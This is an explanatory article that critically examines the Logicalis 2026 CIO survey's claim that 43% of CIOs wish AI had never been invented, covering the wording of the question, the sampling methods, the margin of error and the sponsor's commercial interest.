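# The Logicalis survey in which nearly half of CIOs wished AI had never been invented

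## What is the Logicalis CIO survey, and what did it report in 2026?

In 2026 the IT services company Logicalis reported that 43% of the chief information officers (CIOs) in its annual survey "often wish" artificial intelligence had never been invented. The interviews took place at the end of 2025, and the main results came out on 3 March. The 43% figure was in print by 6 March, but it spread through a press release about security dated 13 April.

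A chief information officer (CIO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's computer systems and data. The CIO oversees the networks and software that staff use, the contracts with their suppliers, and usually at least part of the organisation's cybersecurity. If the payroll system stops or customer records leak, the CIO has to explain it to the board. AI has added to these responsibilities. In the Brazilian edition of the full report, Logicalis (2026) reported that 59% of respondents make the final decision on implementing AI. Only 36% were extremely confident that they had the guidance and good practice to lead AI projects well.

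### The companies involved

Logicalis builds and runs IT for other organisations, covering cloud computing, networks, collaboration tools and security. Much of this is the work of a managed service provider, a company paid to run part of other organisations' IT. In its main press release on the survey, Logicalis (2026) reported more than 7,000 staff in 30 territories, over 10,000 clients and annualised revenue of $1.63 billion. A corporate report from Logicalis (2026) lists just over 4,000 staff in 20 territories because it excludes the Latin American business.

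Datatec, a technology group listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, owns Logicalis. It splits Logicalis into two divisions, one for Latin America and one for everywhere else, and has a third business that distributes networking and security products.

Security has been a growing part of what Logicalis sells. In February 2026 its US arm bought Maple Woods Enterprises, a subcontractor that had helped develop and deliver its managed security service. In August it bought Loial, a New Mexico firm with expertise in cybersecurity and managed services (Davison, 2026, *Logicalis US expands with Loial acquisition*). In October Logicalis won an industry award, partly for its investment in managed security (Gibson, 2026, *Logicalis recognised as Canalys Forum EMEA Partner of the Year*). A finding about missing skills or weak defences therefore also describes demand for Logicalis's services, though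 this doesn't make the survey wrong.

Logicalis commissioned the survey from Vanson Bourne, an independent market research firm, which interviewed 1,000 people in Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Asia-Pacific and the Americas. All the releases described below draw on that one round of interviews.

### The 2026 report

The survey is annual, and its theme changes. The 2025 edition was about the return on innovation, and nearly all CIOs reported regularly to their boards on what technology spending had earned, according to Digitalisation World's *Logicalis 2025 CIO Report*. The 2026 edition, *Harnessing AI: IT Leadership in the Next Era of Enterprise Technology*, is the twelfth and is almost entirely about AI. Logicalis (2026) calls it "our most controversial report to date" on its page for British and Irish readers. There are several regional editions and translations. Logicalis (2026) explains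 on its Asia-Pacific page that the core findings are the same in all of them and that each local edition adds an introduction by the regional chief executive.

The first of the report's four chapters, "Setting the AI Agenda", covers pace and direction. Almost all respondents (94%) said their organisation's appetite for AI had grown over the past year, and 51% thought adoption was moving too fast. Demand for innovation was the most common driver, at 48%. Only 46% said their AI strategy was fully aligned with the wider business plan or with the organisation's main performance measures. The other 54% may be going ahead with AI projects without an agreed way to judge their value or decide which should come first. A majority (58%) also said business units and the central IT leadership did not fully agree on priorities.

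On its US page for the report, Logicalis (2026) describes the 94% as CIOs who "increase AI spend", but respondents had reported a greater appetite, not necessarily a bigger budget. The error is small, but it is a reason to check the fullest available wording of any figure from this survey, including the 43%.

The second chapter, "From Confidence to Capability", covers what AI has delivered so far. Respondents saw the greatest effect in forecasting and data analysis (56%), followed by customer experience and service delivery (45% each). However, 65% lacked strong confidence that they could take AI beyond pilots, and 62% lacked strong confidence that their spending had produced measurable value, nearly the same share as in the 2025 edition.

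This chapter also includes the result Logicalis has publicised most widely, that 89% of CIOs described their organisation's approach to AI as "learning as we go". That could describe the early years of almost any office technology, and according to the report, it gets projects started quickly. But a tool that one team set up as an experiment may have no settled owner and no record of how it reaches its results, which becomes a problem once a whole company depends on it or an auditor asks about it.

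Lack of internal technical skills was a barrier to AI adoption for 88% of the CIOs surveyed. Logicalis's main release called skills the most frequently cited constraint, but regulation and compliance also stood at 88%, data problems at 87% and infrastructure at 84%, so the ranking means little. The British results suggest that the totals are high because they include barriers that respondents don't consider significant. In Britain, 81% named a lack of skills as a barrier but only 27% called it a significant one, according to Enterprise Times' *Logicalis reports high AI adoption among UK CIOs* (2026). If the worldwide answers divide in a similar way, most of the 88% would not call their lack of skills a significant barrier.

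The third chapter, "Managing Security in the AI Era", covers malware (software written to do harm), ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's files, or threatens to publish them, until the victim pays) and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file). Respondents ranked AI not far behind these older threats as a source of risk, so Logicalis argues that AI has become part of an organisation's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could get in. The chapter also covers AI governance, which is an organisation's rules, records and checks for deciding which AI its people may use, who may use it and on what data. Some 62% of respondents admitted they had compromised on governance because they lacked the knowledge or capability to do it properly.

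The last chapter, "The Next Frontier", covers AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software and accounts they have been given access to. A chatbot might draft a reply to a supplier, while an agent could also send it, change the order and update the accounts. Six in ten respondents expected their organisation to invest in agents within twelve months, and 72% planned further spending on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The chapter argues that people can question a system that only advises them, but a system that acts needs limits set in advance and someone who answers for its mistakes. On jobs, 40% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, while 31% expected headcount to rise. In the next few years, 94% expected to use managed service providers, and 47% thought outside partners would deliver core IT services.

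The text of the Brazilian edition does not mention that 43% of CIOs wished AI had never been invented. That finding became known through press releases issued after the first one.

### How the results came out

Logicalis's main global release, on 3 March 2026, focused on organisations investing in AI faster than they could manage it. It led with the growing appetite for AI, the "learning as we go" result and the skills shortage, then covered worries about an "AI bubble" and energy use. It did not mention CIOs wishing that AI had never been invented.

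Three days later, the finding that nearly half of CIOs wished AI had never been invented appeared in several places. The British release contrasted appetite for AI with caution about it. Enterprise Times listed the wish last of four highlights, after the finding that 61% of UK CIOs had an AI strategy not fully aligned with the business plan. IT Brief UK also reported the British figure for the wish, which was slightly lower than the global one. Both outlets linked the wish to the challenges AI presents, without singling out security.

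The Irish release gave the 43% figure far more prominence. The text printed by Irish Tech News gives it in the opening sentence, as a sign of the pressure on IT leaders to manage a technology that is spreading faster than the frameworks meant to support it. Knowles (2026) also opened *CIOs warn AI adoption is racing ahead of governance* with the figure on 6 March. TechCentral.ie's *CIOs frustrated as AI frameworks fail to keep up with pace* (2026), published the same day and taken largely from the Irish release, left it out.

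A second Irish release followed in April, built around the 89%. IT Brief UK's *CIOs learn on the go as AI pressure mounts at firms* (2026) reported it on 9 April. The release text in Sync NI's *9 out of 10 global CIOs admit to “learning on the go”* refers to "new research", though this was the same survey, by then more than three months old. The release also gave a more reassuring picture of energy efficiency. In March, Logicalis had warned that only 41% of CIOs were extremely confident that their organisation gave priority to energy efficiency when deploying AI. In the April release, 82% confirmed that it was a priority. The two figures are compatible if the larger one includes CIOs who were fairly confident, as it probably does.

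Logicalis then published a security release, *Securing AI becomes top priority* (2026), on 13 April. Its theme was that CIOs now rank AI alongside malware, ransomware and phishing as a major risk. The first bullet point under the headline covers a shortage of security skills and the blind spots created by shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without the IT department's approval or knowledge, and ends by stating that almost half of CIOs wish AI had never been invented. The wish is mentioned again in the body of the release, at the end of a paragraph about breaches, slower responses to incidents and budgets for ransom payments. A reader who first saw the figure here would naturally take it for a finding about security.

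CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, covered the finding in a short brief on the April press release. The brief described the source as a report "published Monday". The press release came out that Monday, but the survey's main results had been public for almost six weeks. CIO Dive was more careful about why CIOs wished AI had never been invented, attributing the wish to the challenges of AI in general. However, it presented the results alongside Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic had just announced in which large technology firms use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix weaknesses in software. The respondents had answered the survey months earlier, so they could not have been reacting to that news. Quinn's *Half of CIOs Say AI Is Moving Too Fast to Manage* also repeats the "just under half" wording, under a subheading that mentions expanding attack surfaces.

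Logicalis Australia released its national findings in August, at least seven months after the CIOs had answered the survey. *Australian CIOs warn AI ambition outpaces governance* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that only 17% of Australian CIOs were extremely confident that they had the guidance, governance and practical frameworks to manage AI well, compared with 36% worldwide, and that 34% had an AI strategy fully aligned with the business plan. Lisa Fortey, who runs Logicalis in Australia and New Zealand, said that more than half of CIOs wished AI had never been invented, and called this perhaps "the most sobering finding" of the research. She attributed it to the difficulty of governing a technology that organisations were adopting so quickly.

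## How many respondents wished AI had never been invented, and what did they agree to?

About 430 of the survey's 1,000 respondents, or 43%, wished AI had never been invented. Logicalis paraphrases their answer in its releases but doesn't publish the question or the answer options. This omission matters because a small change in wording can make passing frustration look like a judgment on the technology.

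### The figures by country

The Irish release, reproduced in Sync NI's *43% of Global CIOs wish AI had never been invented*, says that 43% of CIOs worldwide and 38% of those in Ireland and the UK wished this. *UK CIOs race to adopt AI but governance lags behind* (Tarre, 2026) attributes the 38% to the UK alone. Logicalis runs Britain and Ireland as one business, so the two labels probably describe the same respondents. Either way, their share was five points below the worldwide figure, so the average elsewhere must have been somewhat above 43%.

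Australia may be one of the places that raised the average. Lisa Fortey of Logicalis Australia named no country when she said "more than 50 per cent of CIOs", but Lagonsin quotes her in an article about the Australian findings, and she can't have meant the worldwide result, which is 43%. An Australian majority is compatible with that result. Logicalis reports over 300 respondents in the region on its Asia-Pacific page. Even if 51% of them wished AI had never been invented, the other 700 or so respondents would need to average just under 40%, close to the British and Irish result, to produce 43% overall.

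It could also be a slip, since 51% of respondents worldwide said adoption was moving too fast, and a speaker could easily confuse the two findings. Logicalis has mixed up figures from this survey before. Its April security release gives the share of CIOs who say employees put data security at risk through AI as 57% in the bullet points but 62% in the body, and 62% is the figure for CIOs who had compromised on governance. The Australian majority is plausible but unconfirmed, and a national sample drawn from those 300 people would be small.

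Logicalis's regional pages don't add any more countries. The key figures it lists for American readers leave out the wish that AI had never been invented, as do those for Asia-Pacific and for Britain and Ireland. The 43% in the Brazilian edition is the share of CIOs who saw a strong effect of AI on innovation and idea generation, not the share who wished AI had never been invented.

In the survey, 43% of CIOs wished AI had never been invented, so "more than four in ten" would be closer than "nearly half", the usual description in the press.

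### How the wording changed

The published versions differ in wording. The Irish release includes the word "often", while British coverage omits it and adds an opening condition. Enterprise Times reported that 38% of CIOs wished AI hadn't been invented "given the challenges it presents". Tarre used almost the same words, so the phrase very likely comes from Logicalis's British release and not from a journalist.

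*Securing AI becomes top priority as CIOs rank AI alongside malware, ransomware* (Logicalis, April 2026) gives two wordings of the wish that AI had never been invented. The body of the release includes the word "often", but the summary at the top does not.

| Where the wording appeared | Share | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Irish release, in Sync NI | 43% worldwide, 38% in Ireland and the UK | "often wish AI had never been invented" |
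| Headline in Sync NI | 43% | "wish AI had never been invented" |
| British findings, in Enterprise Times | 38% | "given the challenges it presents, they wish AI hadn't been invented" |
| April release by Logicalis, summary | "almost half" | "wish AI had never been invented" |
| April release by Logicalis, body | "just under half" | "often wish AI had not been invented" |
| Fortey, in Lagonsin | "more than 50 per cent" | "wished AI had never been invented" |

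Shorter versions of the finding tend to leave out "often." Business Eye's *43% Of Global CIOs Wish AI Had Never Been Invented* (2026) has the same headline as Sync NI's article, and both print the same release text, which includes "often" in its first sentence. Two outlets are unlikely to have shortened the finding in identical words by chance, so Logicalis probably wrote the headline. CIO Dive put "not been invented" in quotation marks, which matches the body of the April release, but left out the "often" that comes before those words there.

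Knowles and Quinn, however, both kept the word, as did Williams (2026) in *CIOs rank AI as a growing cyber risk, survey finds*.

Computer Weekly, in *Logicalis: Customers struggling with rapid AI deployments*, gave no percentage and reported that some CIOs wished AI had never been invented "because of the challenges it posed" to IT teams. The opening condition, "Given the challenges", may have been part of the sentence that Vanson Bourne put to respondents. If so, Computer Weekly turned a premise of the question into a reason that CIOs had offered. CIO Dive did much the same.

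### What respondents probably agreed to

The British and Irish versions together suggest that respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a statement like "Given the challenges it presents, I often wish AI had not been invented". This reconstruction could be wrong in two ways. Logicalis's British staff may have added the opening phrase as an explanation. Or Vanson Bourne may have asked how frequently respondents had the wish, in which case "often" was one of the possible answers and the 43% leaves out everyone who chose "sometimes".

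If respondents did rate their agreement, the 43% probably includes both those who agreed mildly and those who agreed strongly. If the split was similar to that in the British answers on skills, only about a third of that group strongly agreed.

"Often" makes the statement a report about a recurring feeling. Someone who runs a restaurant may often wish they had never opened it and still refuse an offer to buy it. A CIO who had felt this way only once ought to have disagreed with the statement. Without "often", the short headline reads as a settled opinion that the world would be better off without AI, which exaggerates how firm the view is. It also omits how regularly the respondents said they felt it.

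The phrase "given the challenges it presents" reminds respondents of AI's drawbacks just before they answer, and none of the published versions also mentions its benefits. Some people may also have thought they were being told to consider only the challenges, in which case they could agree without believing that AI does more harm than good. Fewer people would presumably have agreed with a statement that began "given the benefits it brings".

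The choice between "never" and "not" matters less. "Never" is more emphatic, but both describe an impossible change to the past. A CIO can agree without cancelling a project, giving up a budget or arguing with the board, so agreeing commits them to much less than supporting a ban or a pause would. "AI" is also vague. Some respondents may have had chatbots and agents in mind, while others may have included the fraud detection and spam filters that IT departments have run for many years.

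### Agreeing out of habit

Agree-or-disagree statements are prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some agree out of politeness. Others are in a hurry, and agreeing takes less effort than thinking of objections.

Researchers can detect the bias by reversing the statement. If the direction of the wording made no difference, the share who accept a claim would equal the share who reject its opposite. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts surveyed people in the United States and China about political facts and conspiracy theories, and reversed some of the statements. They found that one-directional statements had inflated the apparent number of believers by up to 50%, which would make a true 20% look like 30%.

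Another method is to make people choose between two statements. The Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment in which 55% of respondents agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace, but only 33% chose that statement when the alternative favoured diplomacy.

Both experiments used political questions, and neither sampled executives. CIOs know workplace AI far better than most people know foreign policy, so fewer of them may agree out of habit. But the Logicalis questionnaire was evidently long, and senior managers have good reason to hurry through it.

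A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of respondents would have agreed with any statement at all. They supply 10 of the 43 percentage points. The remaining 33 points come from the other 90% of respondents, so among those who weighed the statement the share who agreed is

(0.43 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.37, or about 37%.

If 20% of respondents would agree with any statement, the share of the rest who wished AI had never been invented would fall to 29%. This assumes that nobody disagrees out of habit. If 10% habitually agreed and 5% habitually disagreed, the share among the rest would be 39%.

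Another result from the survey may limit how many respondents could have been agreeing with everything. Logicalis reported in its main release that 16% of respondents lacked a continuity plan in case a key AI provider became unavailable. If Vanson Bourne asked about this with an agree-or-disagree statement, then at most 16% of respondents agreed with everything, and at least 32% of the others agreed with the wish on its merits. If respondents instead picked their answer from a list of plans, the 16% sets no such limit. On any of these assumptions, a substantial minority still agreed with the wish on its merits.

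Question order could also have raised the figure. The survey covered an AI bubble, dependence on a single supplier and the dangers of unchecked AI. Respondents who had just agreed with several such worries would be gloomier when asked whether they wished AI had never been invented. Logicalis's releases do not give the order of the questions.

A fairer test would be harder to write than it sounds. One person could honestly agree with both the survey's statement and its apparent opposite, "I am often glad that AI exists", because they can have both feelings in the same week. A forced choice would avoid this by asking whether, on balance, the respondent would prefer a world with AI or one without it. That would measure a considered preference. Nobody can work out from the 43% how many CIOs would choose the world without AI.

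### How Logicalis interprets the figure

Logicalis's executives treat the answer as sincere, though they disagree about its cause. Bob Bailkoski, the group's chief executive, wrote in *Navigating AI risk*, an article for a security trade magazine, that the wish "isn't just tech fatigue" but "a candid admission that AI has rewritten the risk landscape". However, the CIOs probably agreed to a sentence somebody else had written rather than volunteering a confession about security. The closest any published version of that sentence comes to giving a reason is the general word "challenges", so whether security was behind their answers needs separate evidence. Bailkoski wants companies to build in controls from the start and know when to bring in outside specialists, a service Logicalis sells, rather than stop adopting AI.

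The March comments were more about management than attack. Mairead Malone, who leads Logicalis in Ireland, said in the Irish release that CIOs were "sending a warning sign", and in the same sentence that AI's benefits justified widespread adoption. Neil Eke, chief executive for the UK and Ireland, said the research revealed "realism" and not hesitation. He was describing the survey as a whole, and the same line appears in Portuguese in the conclusion of Logicalis's Brazilian edition, so it is as much the company's agreed message as Eke's own view.

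Fortey gave the most specific explanation, that adoption has moved faster than governance. She also said the wish is "not a rejection of AI's potential". That fits the likely wording of the statement, since a CIO could often wish AI had never been invented because of its challenges and still think highly of its benefits.

Her point about speed fits the national results badly. Only 32% of Australian respondents said their organisation was adopting AI too quickly, compared with 36% in Britain and 51% worldwide. If speed were the main cause, Australian CIOs should have been among the least likely to wish AI had never been invented, but Fortey's figure would put them well above the average. If more than half of them did wish this, at least 18% wished it without thinking their own organisation was adopting AI too quickly.

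Australian CIOs stood out more for their doubts about results and planning. According to Lagonsin, 84% were not strongly confident that their AI spending had produced measurable value, compared with 62% worldwide, and 71% lacked strong confidence in their AI plans for the next two to three years, compared with 55%. Slightly fewer admitted compromising on governance (57% against 62%). If the Australian majority is real, disappointment with AI's results may explain it better than the pace of adoption does.

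## How far can the answers stand for CIOs in general?

Logicalis describes its survey respondents as "over 1,000 CIOs" in the opening paragraphs of its releases. In the method note at the foot of the same releases, it calls them 1,000 "Business and IT professionals" involved in digital transformation and cloud computing, at organisations with more than 250 employees. That group could also include network managers and people who work in finance or operations. If the note is accurate, the 43% figure comes from a mixed group of managers, and the share among actual CIOs could be higher or lower.

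The note may be out of date. It lists experience with cloud computing as the qualification for a survey that is almost entirely about AI, so Logicalis could have copied it from an earlier edition. But another detail also suggests that some respondents were not CIOs. Knowles reported that most respondents were involved in decisions on implementing AI, which implies that some were not, and few CIOs would have no part in such decisions. Only 59% called themselves the final decision-maker, but this is weaker evidence because many CIOs need approval from a chief executive or a board.

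A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of jobs could matter. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 respondents were CIOs. If half of the other 400 wished AI had never been invented, they would account for 200 of the 430 people who did, leaving 230 CIOs, or 38% of the 600. If only a third of the others did, the share among CIOs would be just under 50%.

Knowles also gives an upper limit of 5,000 employees, which Logicalis's method note doesn't mention. If that is right, the survey left out the largest banks, retailers and government departments. These have the biggest technology budgets and can hire specialists to manage AI, so their CIOs might feel differently about it.

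### What Logicalis has not published

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is a professional body for pollsters and survey researchers. Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) calls on them to disclose the exact wording of the questions, the source of the sample, any quotas, any rewards for respondents, the weighting and the quality checks. AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow the code, including non-members.

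Logicalis meets part of this standard. It names itself as the sponsor and Vanson Bourne as the interviewer, and gives the number of interviews, the regions and a rough date. It leaves out the wording of the questions, the respondents' job titles and the number of interviews in each country. It also doesn't explain in its releases how Vanson Bourne found people, how many it approached, what it paid them, or whether it weighted the answers (counted some respondents more heavily to correct an imbalance). The Brazilian edition of the full report has no method note.

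Other Vanson Bourne clients have published more about their samples. The software company Unit4 broke down a 2025 survey of 600 finance and IT decision-makers by location, with 175 in the United States, 100 in Britain, 50 in France and similar round numbers elsewhere. These look like quotas, or targets set in advance for how many people to interview in each group. Logicalis's round total of 1,000 suggests that Vanson Bourne used quotas for that survey too.

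Vanson Bourne says little publicly about how it recruits respondents. On its page about the *VB Community*, the company describes an "expert network of IT and business decision-makers" whose members go through "several steps of verification", but doesn't explain them.

PaidFromSurveys' *Vanson Bourne Community Review (Full Details + Rating)* gives a fuller account, written for people who want to earn extra money by answering surveys. The reviewer registered online and reported that applicants had to give a LinkedIn profile and a company address, and usually waited about a week for a decision. Surveys usually paid about £5, which members could take as an Amazon gift card or give to charity. This is one person's experience and weak evidence, but it shows that people can apply to join, and that Vanson Bourne accepted someone who had tried hundreds of other survey sites, which would be unusual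 for a CIO.

The same reviewer found that the community operates only in Britain. If that is still true, Vanson Bourne must have recruited most of Logicalis's respondents outside it, probably through panels run by other companies. In *Our B2B market research services*, Vanson Bourne advertises access to a "global network" of business respondents but doesn't name any suppliers.

### Random samples and opt-in panels

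To draw a random sample, researchers start with a list that covers all or nearly all of the population they want to study. AAPOR (2022) gives the examples of every phone number or home address in the United States. The researchers then choose from the list by chance, so nobody can volunteer, and they can use statistical theory to estimate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure.

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Researchers can choose among the members, but they can't control who joins or easily tell how members differ from everyone else. CIOs who join may be unusually interested in new technology, or they may have complaints to air. Those most overwhelmed by AI may have no time for surveys. Logicalis hasn't confirmed that Vanson Bourne used opt-in panels, but everything Vanson Bourne has published about its community suggests it did.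 A random sample would have been hard to draw anyway, because there is no complete list of the world's CIOs.

An AAPOR taskforce on online opt-in panels found no generally accepted theoretical basis for projecting their results to the general population. It advised researchers to avoid calling such samples representative, according to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*. Vanson Bourne, however, promises clients "robust, representative data".

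Pew Research Center (2023) compared the accuracy of randomly recruited survey panels with that of opt-in samples. It gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults from three sources of each kind and checked their answers against reliable government statistics on 28 subjects, including voting, health and work. The average error was twice as large in the opt-in samples. There are no government statistics on how many CIOs wish AI had never been invented, so nobody can check the 43% in the same way.

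Some of the error comes from people who don't answer honestly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked an opt-in sample of 11,114 American adults four questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station. Nearly as many said they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920. In total, 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

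Opt-in surveys pay a small reward for each one completed, so bogus respondents earn the most by qualifying for as many as possible and finishing them quickly. In a survey of executives, that means claiming to be an executive. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center found that 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

Mercer found that careless respondents also tend to choose whichever answer comes first. Across 13 questions, putting an option at the top of the list instead of the bottom raised its share by an average of seven percentage points. Carelessness would have inflated the 43% if Vanson Bourne listed agreement first when it asked whether CIOs wished AI had never been invented, and reduced it if disagreement came first.

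Quality checks help, but some work badly. Removing everyone who failed the trap questions cut the average order effect by more than half. Matching respondents to voter records by name and address made the sample worse, because many honest people refused to give their details and some bogus respondents gave matching details, possibly someone else's. A LinkedIn profile and a company address offer some protection against people posing as CIOs, but anyone can copy them from a real executive.

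AI has made the checks harder to design. In the conference talk *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026) cited work by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI bots in 6% to about 20% of responses on most of the panels they examined, and in 41% on one. Vanson Bourne may well have kept bots out of the Logicalis survey, but Logicalis has published nothing about the checks used.

These figures don't transfer directly to a survey of managers. Pew Research Center bought its test sample from a general marketplace for survey respondents, and a specialist business panel that reviews applications should do better. But *The Right Blend* (2024), by the research company Ipsos, reported that business panels contain many unqualified people and that their quality varies by supplier and country. Expert networks did better, though none supplied only high-quality respondents. Vanson Bourne calls its community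 an "expert network", but open registration and a £5 gift card sound more like an ordinary business panel.

### The margin of error

Pollsters usually report a margin of error, the range within which a result would normally fall if they repeated the survey with new random samples. If Vanson Bourne had drawn its 1,000 respondents at random, the margin at the usual 95% level would be

1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3.1 percentage points.

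Here 0.43 is the share who wished AI had never been invented, 0.57 is the share who didn't, and 1.96 is the multiplier that makes the range wide enough to include the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples. The true share would probably lie between 40% and 46%, so it would be very unlikely that most CIOs worldwide wished this.

National results would be much less certain. With 100 respondents in a country, the margin of error around 43% is 9.7 points. Logicalis hasn't published how many people Vanson Bourne interviewed in Britain and Ireland, but if it was about 100, the true figure behind the 38% there could be anywhere from roughly 28% to 48%. The five-point gap between that result and the worldwide one could then be due to chance, and so could a narrow Australian majority.

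None of these margins strictly applies to volunteers. The formula assumes that researchers picked people at random from the whole population, and it measures only the error due to chance. It doesn't account for who joins a panel, who lies about their job or who answers carelessly. Interviewing 10,000 panel members instead of 1,000 would reduce the calculated margin to about one percentage point, but any bias in recruitment would remain.

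Researchers do apply the formula to opt-in samples, and AAPOR (2016) listed it among four common ways of estimating the precision of such samples. Under AAPOR's current code, anyone who publishes such an estimate has to explain the assumptions behind it. Anyone who publishes no estimate should state that the sample was not random and how this could affect the results. Logicalis's releases contain neither a margin of error nor such a warning. The 3.1 points are best treated as a minimum.

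### How the mix of countries affects the total

Quotas also affect a worldwide figure, because countries differ. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 respondents came from Asia-Pacific and half of them wished AI had never been invented, while 40% of the other 700 did. That makes 150 plus 280 people, or 43% of the total. If only 150 respondents had come from the region and the percentages within each group had stayed the same, the total would have been 41.5%.

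No mix of countries is obviously correct. Vanson Bourne could have matched the sample to the number of CIOs in each country, if that were known, to the number of large employers, or to the places where Logicalis does business. Each choice would give a slightly different percentage for "CIOs globally".

The effect of the quotas is probably small. In Logicalis's published Asia-Pacific results, 59% of respondents had compromised on governance, against 62% worldwide, and 78% were seriously concerned about unchecked AI, against 76%. *AI adoption* (Milburn, 2026) reports that appetite for AI had grown at 90% of British respondents' organisations, compared with 94% worldwide. With gaps this narrow, even a large change in the quotas would move most totals by only a point or two. A mixture of job titles, or a few hundred careless answers, could distort the results more.

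### Where the publicity departs from the report

Even a good sample is of little use if the published figures are wrong. The Brazilian edition, *Aproveitando o poder da IA* (2026), includes most of the survey's other results, so readers can check how accurately Logicalis has repeated them elsewhere.

| Subject | Brazilian edition | Releases and web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Employees putting data security at risk | 57% | 57% and 62% in the April release |
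| Full visibility of AI tools in use | 37% in the text, 27% in a pull quote | 37% in the April release |
| Growth in AI | 94% report more appetite | 94% "increase AI spend" on the US page |
| Taking AI beyond pilots | 65% not strongly confident | Two-thirds "don't believe they can" in the March release |
| Managing AI's environmental impact | 39% extremely confident | 39% "confident" on the US page |
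| Shortage of security skills | 30% name it as a notable weakness | 94% report one in the April release |

The 27% figure for visibility is probably a mistake, like the mix-up over risky employees. It appears only in a pull quote, while the text beside it and the April release both give 37%. The two figures for security skills may both be right, if nearly everyone had some shortage but fewer than a third considered it a notable weakness.

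The changes of wording are more worrying, because they alter what respondents said. A CIO who is fairly confident about taking AI beyond pilots is among the 65% who are not strongly confident, but the March release counts that CIO as someone who doesn't believe it can be done. Logicalis's US page similarly makes respondents look less sure by dropping "extremely" from the result on environmental impact.

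Logicalis may have made a bigger change on its British and Irish page, where it states that 66% of CIOs "have yet to realise any measurable business value from AI". The closest worldwide result is the 62% who lacked strong confidence that their spending had produced such value. If both figures come from the same question, Logicalis has reported doubt about the returns as a complete absence of them.

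Journalists have also changed the findings. Quinn's article describes the 94% with a growing appetite for AI as firms reporting "a sharp increase in adoption", but a company can want more AI without installing any.

Most of these changes make a result sound more dramatic, and several make CIOs sound more troubled than their answers did. The 43% therefore calls for caution, because it doesn't appear in the Brazilian edition and can't be checked against it. The number is probably right, since Logicalis repeated it and released a separate British and Irish figure alongside it, but the wording attached to it is less certain.

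### The sponsor's interest

Logicalis is a managed service provider, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the difficulties of AI. In its March release, it reported that 94% of organisations plan to lean on such providers for help with "AI governance, scaling and sustainability". The Brazilian edition gives the same 94% as the share who expect to use them in the next few years, but doesn't list those purposes. Many of these organisations may already pay a provider to run their networks and plan to keep doing so. Neither document gives the number who already use one, so the 94% is not evidence that worries about AI are creating new demand.

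Logicalis made a similar connection in its April release. It reported that 44% of CIOs were turning to managed services to fill gaps in their security, and its chief executive, Bob Bailkoski, recommended that they build "trusted partnerships" into every AI project. Vanson Bourne openly offers clients studies that "enhance their marketing", and its services page quotes a marketing chief at another company who valued its work as a way "to drive lead generation", or find potential customers.

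A sponsor with this interest can influence a survey without inventing any answers, by asking about problems it knows how to solve and then choosing which results to put in a headline. In April, for example, Logicalis announced that 77% of organisations had suffered a security incident in the past year. The Brazilian edition adds that the figure had been 88% in 2025. Logicalis left out this fall of eleven points, which would have fit poorly in a release about AI-powered threats outpacing companies' defences.

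In Logicalis's defence, an independent firm, Vanson Bourne, did the interviews. It serves many technology companies and would risk its reputation if it made up results for one of them. Logicalis also published findings that don't help it sell AI projects. Two-thirds of respondents feared an AI bubble, and the share without strong confidence in the value of their AI spending had barely changed in a year. It also reported good news, including that more than a third of organisations had sped up their AI work because early trials went well. The wish that AI had never been invented is an odd finding for a technology supplier to advertise, though it attracted far more attention than another result about skills would have.

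Hiring an outside firm protects a survey from interference by the sponsor, but the sponsor then depends on the firm's own checks. Langer describes how the Bible Society, a British charity, commissioned YouGov to survey churchgoing and publicised an apparent revival among young adults. YouGov later apologised after finding that it had not properly applied some of its anti-fraud measures and that the sample contained fraudulent respondents. The Bible Society could not inspect those measures and had relied on YouGov's assurances. Nothing suggests that the same happened with the Logicalis survey, but its readers know less about its checks than the Bible Society knew about YouGov's.

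## Were security risks the reason for the wish?

Some respondents may well have had security in mind when they wished AI had never been invented, but nothing Logicalis has published shows that it was the main reason. Neither the report nor the releases contain a question about CIOs' reasons for the wish. Logicalis first attributed the wish to the speed of adoption, then five weeks later presented it among findings on security.

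### The security answers

In the 2026 report, 33% of respondents named malware and ransomware as a significant risk, 30% named phishing and 28% named AI itself. A third seems too low for the share of CIOs who see malware as a significant risk, so Vanson Bourne probably let them choose only a few threats from a list. If so, the 28% is the share who put AI among the worst threats, and others may also have thought it dangerous. In its March release, Logicalis reported that 76% of CIOs had serious concerns about unchecked AI.

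The survey also covered AI's effect on daily security work. According to the Brazilian edition by Logicalis, 34% of respondents thought AI had created new blind spots, 35% thought it had weakened their ability to detect breaches, and 41% said they now responded to incidents more slowly. These are the survey's most direct signs that AI has made a CIO's job harder, though only a minority reported each problem. Logicalis hasn't published how many said AI had improved detection or response, which AI security products are meant to do.

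Respondents were more critical of how their own organisations handled AI. Two-thirds (66%) said staff got too little training in AI's risks and responsible use, 57% said employees were endangering data security through AI tools, and 62% had compromised on governance. Logicalis added in the April release that only 48% kept audit trails of what their AI systems had done. A CIO could fix much of this with training, rules and better records, so these answers concern management at least as much as attackers.

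The April release also reported that 68% had raised their budgets for cleaning up after breaches and paying ransoms. Logicalis introduced this figure with "As a result", after listing blind spots, weaker detection and slower response. Only 41% reported slower response, so at least 27% of respondents must have raised these budgets for some other reason. A company might also set aside more money because an insurer demanded it or because hackers had attacked a competitor.

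### Incidents fell while appetite for AI grew

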